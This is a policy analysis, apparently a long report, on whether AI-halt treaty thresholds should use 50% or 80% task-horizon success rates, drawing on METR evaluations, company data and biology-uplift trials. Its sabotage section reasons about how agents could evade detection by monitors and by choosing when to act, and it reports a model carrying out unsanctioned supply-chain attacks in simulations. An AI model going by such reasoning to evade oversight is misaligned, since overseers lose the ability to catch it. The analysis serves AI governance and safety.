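Computing power limits this approach, though. The 50% agent uses 60% more of it per improvement than the 80% agent, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease. An agent's mistake can also make a good idea look bad. Unless the lab checks why each experiment failed, it will drop half of its good ideas with the 50% agent, compared with a fifth with the 80% agent.

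### What a person's check costs

METR made the main argument for a high success rate in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It was assessing whether AI could soon make researchers more than ten times faster, which it treats as a possible first step towards an AI takeover. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would require engineering to be almost fully automated, with minimal oversight. Reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. Someone who spends an hour checking work that would have taken ten hours to write can't go more than ten times faster, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

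Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, writing the instructions for an agent takes no time, and checking the agent's attempt takes one hour and is always accurate. If attempts are independent, the person can send failed work back until it passes, which takes $1/p$ hours of checking on average at a success rate of $p$. If retries are useless, the person checks once and does the failed tasks by hand, which takes $1 + 10(1-p)$ hours on average.

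| After a failure | Who checks | Human time per finished task at 50% | Human time per finished task at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries again until it succeeds | A person, for one hour | 2 h | 1 h 15 min |
| The person does the task | A person, for one hour | 6 h | 3 h |
| The agent tries again until it succeeds | A computer | None | None |
| The person does the task | A computer | 5 h | 2 h |

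If a computer checks the work and retries succeed, the success rate has no effect on human time. If a person checks the work and retries don't succeed, the 80% agent makes the person 3.3 times faster and the 50% agent only 1.7 times faster. Retries help little if successes follow the pattern that METR found for GPT-5, which failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. In that case, allowing two or three attempts before the person takes over reduces the six hours only to 5 hours and 40 minutes, because the person spends much of the saved time checking attempts at tasks the agent can't solve.

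The same arithmetic gives the success rate needed for any speed-up. If checking takes a fraction $c$ of the time the task would take by hand, and a person redoes every failure, a speed-up of $S$ requires

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{S} + c$$

| Speed-up | Free checking | Checking takes 5% | Checking takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 3 times | 67% | 72% | 77% |
| 5 times | 80% | 85% | 90% |
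| 10 times | 90% | 95% | 100% |

In this table, a 50% success rate is roughly enough to double a researcher's output on a task, and 80% is roughly enough to triple it. Neither of METR's two levels corresponds to a tenfold speed-up. In a January 2026 note for METR, a co-author of the original horizon study wrote that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to check need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

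METR made its argument about agents with a 50% horizon below 20 hours, which public models have since passed, but the arithmetic applies to any agent whose work people still have to read. It also leaves out demands on people's time that are hard to predict. According to the January note, an agent with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to repair. Estimating a speed-up from a horizon would require records of how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers and found little or no gain in productivity even on short tasks, although the best agents had 50% horizons of about an hour.

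Checks also miss mistakes, which then spread to later work. If a check lets through a fifth of bad results, 83% of the 50% agent's accepted results are sound, compared with 95% for the 80% agent. If a project builds on five accepted results, the chance that all five are sound is 40% for the first agent and 78% for the second. In October 2026, for example, a day after releasing a large set of AI-written mathematics, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. A low success rate therefore matters much less in a broad search for one good idea than in a project where each step relies on the last.

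### The AI Futures Project's choice of 80%

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, estimates the task horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

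The forecasters probably wanted a high success rate because, under their definition, the engineers have gone and nobody is left to take over failed work. But the year-long horizon is the more demanding part of the requirement. With a slope of 0.8, an agent with an 80% horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) would succeed on 99% of week-long tasks and have a 50% horizon of almost six years. The forecasters could have set much the same requirement at 50% by naming a longer horizon.

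The choice of 80% affected how well the scenario seemed to be doing. A commenter on tdo's post about GPT-5 pointed out that one of the *AI 2027* curves reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released near the end of that year, had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes and a 50% horizon of about five hours. Anyone who mistakenly compared the curve with the 50% figure would have thought that AI was ahead of schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

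By August the forecasters favoured coding uplift over the task horizon. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using the task horizon had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The uplift method assumes that the gain over unaided work keeps doubling, so engineers who are twice as fast today would later be three times as fast, then five times, then nine.

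The November update relies on a measured speed-up too. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Extrapolating the task horizon at its current pace gives a later date. If the best 80% horizon was between 2.7 and 6.8 hours in November 2026, it must double eight to ten more times to reach a working year, which would take until 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling.

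A measured speed-up avoids the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate, because it already includes the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work. But a figure that outsiders can trust is hard to obtain. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster research also shortens the time between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 80% horizon reaching it. If AI made horizons double ten times as fast, the present delay of 7 to 12 months would shrink to three to five weeks. Negotiators who chose 80% and relied on the 50% horizon for advance notice would lose most of that notice during the acceleration they feared.

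### Success rates inside the companies

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gives success rates for tasks that its researchers handed to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the shares that agents completed without human help. A METR-style success curve drawn through each month's two points, with each task group at its geometric midpoint, gives rough horizons for the same work.

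| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

In seven months the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the implied 80% horizon hardly moved. If a treaty relied on this kind of data, measured progress would be rapid at the 50% level and almost zero at the 80% level. The 80% figures are weak, however, because they come from a curve drawn through two points, one for each group of tasks, and extended to tasks far shorter than those in either group. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent.

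The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. In its September account, OpenAI wrote that a human had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still describes humans as central to AI development.

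Even so, OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make people about 1.7 times as productive. The answers were hypothetical, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. But the checking example gives a similar figure, 1.6, for an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, if checking takes 10% as long as doing the task and retries don't help.

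The other companies' reports use different measures. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated with humans still involved. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. By "led", Anthropic means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself.

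If OpenAI's survey and METR's estimate for Anthropic are roughly right, agents are already speeding up research, even though those at OpenAI fail more than half of their multi-hour tasks. A halt meant to prevent a moderate speed-up would therefore have to use a success rate of 50% or lower. Waiting for 80% makes sense only if the parties accept that speed-up and want to stop something closer to full automation. In that case, even 80% may be too low unless they combine it with a very long horizon.

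### A hundredfold gap

Naam uses the companies' figures to argue that forecasts based on task horizons are badly wrong. The estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success, for the best models on 1 September, is 133 times what Naam derives for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 16 minutes in the table above is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. Naam took the Google data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists as updated on 13 October. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

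One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the capability index behind the 26.7-hour estimate may not be the best measure. Using the 2.7 to 6.8 hours implied by METR's November results instead reduces the gap to a factor of 13 to 45, which is still large.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The 26.7-hour figure is for the best model from any developer, so some of the gap could be a difference between models. Naam's comparison for matching models removes that difference and still gives ratios of 33 and 41, so most of the disagreement remains.

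The third objection is that researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete. This would matter far more at 80% than at 50%. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Leaving such tasks out of OpenAI's October figures would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 to about 34 minutes and the 50% horizon from 2 hours 13 minutes to about three and a half hours, both still well under a day.

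The estimates may also count different people's hours, which could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders when Kwa and colleagues compared them. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, 12 minutes of their time equals 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The upper end of that range overlaps with the horizons implied by METR's results. Naam is probably right that agents do worse on real research than on tests, but the difference is much smaller than a hundredfold.

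The unexplained part still matters for a halt threshold. On METR's tasks, an eight-hour limit at 80% success is at most 1.6 doublings away, which is less than 6 months at METR's current pace. If inspectors use Naam's figure for OpenAI, the limit is more than five doublings away, or about 19 months.

### Human reliability as the standard

No company has published how often its researchers would have completed the same tasks without agents. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to METR's human attempts puts people's success rate at about 22% on the longest tasks in METR's older set, and would put it at about 3% on month-long tasks. If those figures are right, a treaty with a threshold of 80% success on month-long tasks would not trigger a halt until AI was far more reliable than the people METR paid.

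One proposal would therefore replace the fixed percentage with human reliability at each task length. An agent's horizon would be the longest task on which it succeeds at least as often as people do. With $h_a$ and $\beta_a$ for the agent's 50% horizon and slope, and $h_p$ and $\beta_p$ for those of people, the two curves cross at

$$\ln t = \frac{\beta_a \ln h_a - \beta_p \ln h_p}{\beta_a - \beta_p}$$

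GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. On the human-relative measure, AI could overtake people at every task length while its 50% horizon was still finite.

This measure is too unstable for a treaty to use. Its denominator approaches zero as the agent's slope approaches the human one, so small errors have enormous effects. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calculated horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It fell to 36 minutes when the calculation assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

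The human data were also a poor measure of human reliability because, according to the January note for METR, people often failed METR's tasks for irrelevant reasons. A fair test would require paying people enough to keep trying and giving them the same tasks as the agents.

Comparing success rates within a fixed range of task lengths would avoid relying on the unstable point where success crosses the threshold. For AI research, the test could use tasks that a company's researchers now delegate to agents, with some randomly assigned to people working without agents. If those people completed 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks and the agents completed 35%, the agents would succeed at half the human rate. An 80% threshold would then require agents to outperform the staff they might replace.

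## Biological attacks and sabotage: when attempts are few

In cyberattacks, replication and AI research, an agent can usually try again soon after a failure. A biological attack may take months to prepare, and an agent sabotaging the organisation that runs it may lose its access the first time someone notices. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the risk depends on the single-attempt success rate, which seems to make these harms the strongest argument for an 80% threshold. The argument has two weaknesses, which are that attackers may get more attempts than expected and that software tests are a poor guide to performance in laboratory work.

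### Aum Shinrikyo's failures

On 20 March 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The group had already spent years on biological weapons, with less success. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the group opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed a toxin near government buildings and US bases, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, but no people were harmed.

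Bleek concludes in a *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. They didn't expose it either, at least in 1990. Its attempts were slow, but a failed attempt did not end the programme, whereas a failed intrusion into a well-defended network may end the whole operation.

Aum Shinrikyo shows that a determined group may accept a very low success rate for years, but one case can't show that attackers in general persist. The group is famous because it kept going and eventually killed people, whereas a group that gave up after one failure might leave no record. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also points out that there are few cases to analyse.

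Such a group is limited by how many attempts it can make. If the attempts are independent, the success rate it needs on each one falls quickly as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts possible | Success rate needed for a 50% chance overall | Success rate needed for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 29% | 68% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |

A group that could make one attempt a year for five years would need a success rate of only 37% to be 90% sure of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. Aum Shinrikyo's probably were not. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) studies the group's weapons programmes through interviews with key members. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, while trained people find chemical work more familiar (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*,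 2011). If a lack of experience caused the biological failures, more attempts would have achieved little. The group did better after it changed weapons, much as an agent stuck on one task may succeed at a different one.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI can supply the missing experience. Earlier hands-on trials had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. In this one, which ran from June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the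 participants the techniques, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The researchers had assumed certain completion rates to decide how many people to recruit. A separate survey had asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for predictions.

| Completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
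|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Survey forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI finished, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase how often novices completed complex laboratory procedures, but did bring a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

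So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of problems as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol by 4.7. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but a 4.7-fold increase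 in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is consistent with the trial, in which some novices did succeed. But the quoted finding doesn't show how often they succeed, which is what a treaty's success rate has to specify.

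### Repeating a single step

An attacker with one chance at an attack may still have many chances at each stage of the preparation. Suppose a project has $n$ stages, each of which succeeds with probability $p$. If any failure means starting again from the beginning, the average number of stage attempts is

$$\frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}$$

whereas someone who can repeat only the failed stage needs $n/p$. For five stages, starting over takes an average of 62 attempts at a 50% success rate and 10 at 80%. Repeating only the failed stage takes 10 attempts at 50% and 6 at 80%. Most of the 80% agent's advantage disappears when the user can save the work done so far.

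Participants in the 2025 trial could keep trying each task for as long as the study ran. Those who succeeded at growing cells needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without it. For the later tasks, the median was two in both groups. Even so, most participants never completed the harder tasks.

Bad advice explains part of this. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one core task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step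 could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29).

More practice would not have helped the people who were following a wrong plan. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to those plans. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had used the right ones, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even 25 would be only 32% of the AI group. Better advice could therefore greatly increase the number of people who succeed while leaving the success rate well below both 50% and 80%.

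SecureBio's staff also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. Their view is hard to reconcile with how few people finished the trial, unless a motivated person would practise for longer than eight weeks, which seems plausible given Aum Shinrikyo.

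### What software hours say about a laboratory

One group in the trial had AI with a 50% horizon of about two hours on software tasks, the other did not, and their completion rates were almost the same. The longest public horizon has since grown about twelvefold, but no published trial has repeated the experiment with current models, so nobody knows whether laboratory completion rates have also risen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Reflection, an AI developer, is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Reflection's published test of the Beam model covered only written plans.

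The UK AI Security Institute wrote that the growth in horizons extends to other fields, but its examples were mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming, which are all done on a computer. Even among computer tasks, the gap between software and visual computer use equals 19 to 24 months of growth at the current doubling time, much longer than the delay from choosing 80% instead of 50%. The conversion from software to laboratory work is unknown and could easily matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%.

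Tests closer to laboratory work give quite different results for the same models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real experiments and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra, which took over the UK institute's hardest simulated network in all eleven attempts, met 41% of the grading criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well. The agents interpreted past experiments competently but rarely chose the right next one. These scores are shares of criteria met in a single run, so they aren't success rates, but they don't suggest near-perfect reliability. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar test, with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data.

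Automation may eventually turn some physical work into software work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, and they prepare and replenish its supplies and sometimes have to fix equipment. A software horizon would become more informative if such laboratories needed less human help.

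For now, a treaty aimed at biological attacks would do better to measure what people achieve with a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including that a model's help leads to success "across users with a given frequency". The definition doesn't specify the frequency, so negotiators would still have to choose a percentage, but it would be the percentage of people who succeed, not of software tasks an agent completes.

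Laboratory success is also only part of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to remain, such as a lack of intent or of access to materials.

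### Sabotage from inside an organisation

Software tests are more relevant to covert sabotage than to biological attacks, because the sabotage happens on computers. An agent with legitimate access to an organisation's systems might quietly damage its work or weaken its security. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This doesn't establish how often such attacks would succeed, or go unnoticed, in a real organisation.

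If the organisation responds to one discovery by shutting down every copy of the agent, the agent has to avoid detection on every attempt. But a company may run hundreds of agents at once, which creates more chances both to succeed and to be discovered. The table assumes the agents' results are independent.

| Agents attempting sabotage | At least one succeeds, at 10% each | All avoid detection, at 80% each | All avoid detection, at 99% each |
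|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 11% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 37% |

If a single success causes immediate and irreversible damage, a hundred agents that each succeed 10% of the time are more dangerous than one that succeeds 80% of the time. But if the sabotage has to stay hidden for months to do its harm, an 80% success rate is far too low, because for a hundred agents to have even a 50% chance of all avoiding detection, each would need to avoid it 99.3% of the time.

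Copies of one model tend to fail together, though, so a monitoring system may catch every copy that tries a particular trick or miss them all. A hundred copies could then all stay hidden with an average success rate per copy much lower than 99.3%, but they would also be less likely to produce at least one success.

An agent inside an organisation can also choose when to act. If GPT-5 could recognise the third of tasks near its 50% horizon that it always solves, it could attempt only those and almost never fail, even though its measured success rate was 50%. Neither horizon measures how well agents can judge this. METR's tasks also don't include anyone trying to catch the agent, so an 80% horizon on them doesn't mean an 80% chance of going undetected.

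### How much support there is for 80%

Long-lasting covert sabotage is the strongest case for a high success rate, because a single discovery can end it. But it supports a rate closer to 99% than to 80%, and the right test would measure how often the agent avoids detection. An 80% software horizon is a slightly better substitute for that test than a 50% one, because an agent that often makes mistakes will attract attention. For fast sabotage by many agents at once, the threshold should use a success rate of 50% or lower.

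The risk of biological attacks is only a weak reason to choose 80%. An attacker with a single attempt needs it to work, but that doesn't determine how much risk governments should tolerate. If ten groups each made one attempt with a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one attack succeeding would be 89%, so a government would not consider itself safe just because each group would probably fail. Waiting for 80% would make sense if unreliable tools deterred attackers, but Aum Shinrikyo carried on through years of failure. The choice between 50% and 80% on software tasks also matters less here than for the other harms, because neither success rate measures how many people could complete the laboratory work.

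## Whether a treaty should cite 50%, 80% or both

No known draft treaty, bill or company safety policy halts AI training at a stated task horizon, so negotiators have no agreed success rate to copy. Most proposals for an international agreement limit computing power instead. Others describe a dangerous capability in general terms, without specifying how often a model must succeed.

### What existing proposals measure

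*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt until superhuman AI can be developed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitors those above $10^{22}$. The $10^{24}$ limit is deliberately low; training DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about four times as much computing power.

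MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can calculate a training run's computing power in advance, but if they discover a model's abilities only after training, it may be impossible to contain. MIRI also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes about nine times the limit to train today.

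Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found limits on computing power ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. The proposal by the campaign group PauseAI also covers models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, though PauseAI admits that this is hard to predict and enforce. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which computing power determines which models auditors examine and a network of AI safety institutes can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. A task horizon could be one of the auditors' tests under such a treaty.

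*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, defines banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A regulator would have to decide whether a system that matches people on half of its attempts counts. AI companies' promises are just as general. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta's promise to "stop development", OpenAI's to "halt further development" and Anthropic's to "pause the scaling" of new models if their safeguards fall behind.

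Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that the proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A waiting period doesn't require a success rate, but somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier. It also slows development without stopping it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days and 77% in 90 days.

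### METR's projection as a precedent

The nearest precedent is METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which METR used task horizons to judge whether another six months of development at OpenAI would be safe. METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI could have equally capable models in-house 60 days before releasing them. It then projected horizon growth from many resamples of its data and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each date. This gave a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most ways of extending the trend would give less than 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its outer bound.

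At that level, METR expected agents to fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. It assumed the 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it expected agents to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game. With a slope of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon at the 20-hour bound would complete 71% of eight-hour tasks.

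METR also used the 80% horizon to assess whether the model could have secretly sabotaged the evaluation. It thought the model's 80% horizon was unlikely to be above two hours, and took this as a sign that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage.

METR's finding of low risk therefore depended on both horizons being short. A treaty based on the same reasoning would halt development when either horizon became too long, because that would remove part of the case for safety. However, METR considered 20 hours still below the point where danger begins. Scholefield and colleagues describe a relevant argument by Righetti that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't prove it is dangerous.

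The assumed factor of four soon proved too low for at least one model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which was close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI and 10 times the model's 80% horizon. If a treaty had used a factor of four to set limits of 12 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached the 50% limit but been about five months of progress short of the 80% limit.

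METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models is worth copying. If developers' internal models are still 60 days ahead of public ones, the best unreleased models would have a task horizon of about 39 hours, compared with the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models. A treaty that required testing only for released models would miss this difference.

### Five possible rules

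Suppose a treaty sets limits of 40 hours (a working week) at 50% success and 8 hours (a working day) at 80%. The parties could use only one of the limits, halt when a model crosses either, or halt only when a model has crossed both. The table shows what the best model's 50% horizon would be at the halt under each rule. The figures in brackets are months of progress from the 27 hours measured in November 2026.

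| Rule | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% limit only | 40 h (2.0) | 40 h (2.0) | 40 h (2.0) |
| 80% limit only | 81 h (5.7) | 45 h (2.7) | 32 h (0.9) |
| Either limit | 40 h (2.0) | 40 h (2.0) | 32 h (0.9) |
| Both limits | 81 h (5.7) | 45 h (2.7) | 40 h (2.0) |

With a slope of 0.6, the best model reaches 40 hours at 50% when its 80% horizon is only about 4 hours, which then needs one more doubling. With a slope of 1, the model crosses the 80% limit first, when its 50% horizon is 32 hours. Requiring both limits instead of either delays the halt by about 3.6 months in the first case and 1.2 months in the second. For any pair of limits $L_{50}$ and $L_{80}$ and a doubling time $D$, the delay is

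$$D\,\left|\frac{2}{\beta}-\log_2\frac{L_{50}}{L_{80}}\right|$$

The delay is zero when the ratio between the limits equals the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. For limits of 40 hours at 50% and 8 hours at 80%, this happens at a slope of 0.86. If negotiators set the limits close to the ratio between the horizons, the choice of rule would therefore change the date of a halt by much less than the 7 to 12 months that would separate two limits of equal length.

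The 50% horizon can be measured more precisely, which is an advantage of citing only the 50% limit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes at 50% success and from 9 to 80 minutes at 80%. At the current pace, the first range covers 8 months of progress and the second 11. However, a 50% limit alone could miss an unusually dependable model. If a model's success curve had a slope of 1.5, which is steeper than recent models' curves, and its 50% horizon were just below 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be almost 16 hours.

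An 80% limit on its own would catch that model. But with a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon could reach 81 hours before the halt, so an 80% limit alone is poorly suited to guarding against attacks that need only an occasional success.

Halting when either limit is crossed covers both problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose a model is below both limits, but measurement error gives each horizon a 20% chance of appearing above its limit. If the errors were independent, an either-limit rule would have a 36% chance of halting development by mistake, and a rule requiring both limits to be crossed would have a 4% chance. In practice the errors are partly correlated, so the two figures would be closer together.

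Requiring both limits to be exceeded before a halt is the easiest rule to evade, because a developer could avoid the halt by keeping just one of the two figures down. The rule may still appeal to a government that is reluctant to halt, because a second measurement sounds like confirmation.

The fifth option is to set a separate success rate for each harm. This suits the differences between harms, since extortion against many weak targets needs a success rate of only 50% or lower, whereas long-lasting covert sabotage needs one closer to 99%. Separate rates would add little if inspectors read them all off the same software curve, so they are useful only with separate tests, such as tests on networks with active defenders or laboratory trials with people. More tests also mean more chances of error. Four independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false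 alarm 34% of the time.

Separate levels would suit narrower agreements better than they would suit a general halt. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a full pause. A testing agreement could restrict who may use a model that fails a cyber test. A halt in training allows only one response, so the first limit a model crosses would trigger it, regardless of which harm that limit addresses.

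### Whether the second level adds information

The main objection to citing both levels is that the two horizons come from one curve rather than from separate measurements. Once inspectors know the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon adds only the curve's slope. If every model had the same slope, as assumed in the method that predicted best in Barry's tests for METR, the second level would add no information. For example, if the 50% horizon were always 5.2 times the 80% horizon, the limit of 8 hours at 80% would be equivalent to 41.6 hours at 50%, almost the same as the 40-hour limit.

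Some errors move the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on very short tasks to successes, its 50% horizon fell and its 80% horizon rose. If a treaty had set limits of 10 hours at 50% and 2 hours at 80%, the original results would have crossed only the 50% limit, and the improved results only the 80% limit.

| Rule | Original results | With short tasks all successful |
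|---|---|---|
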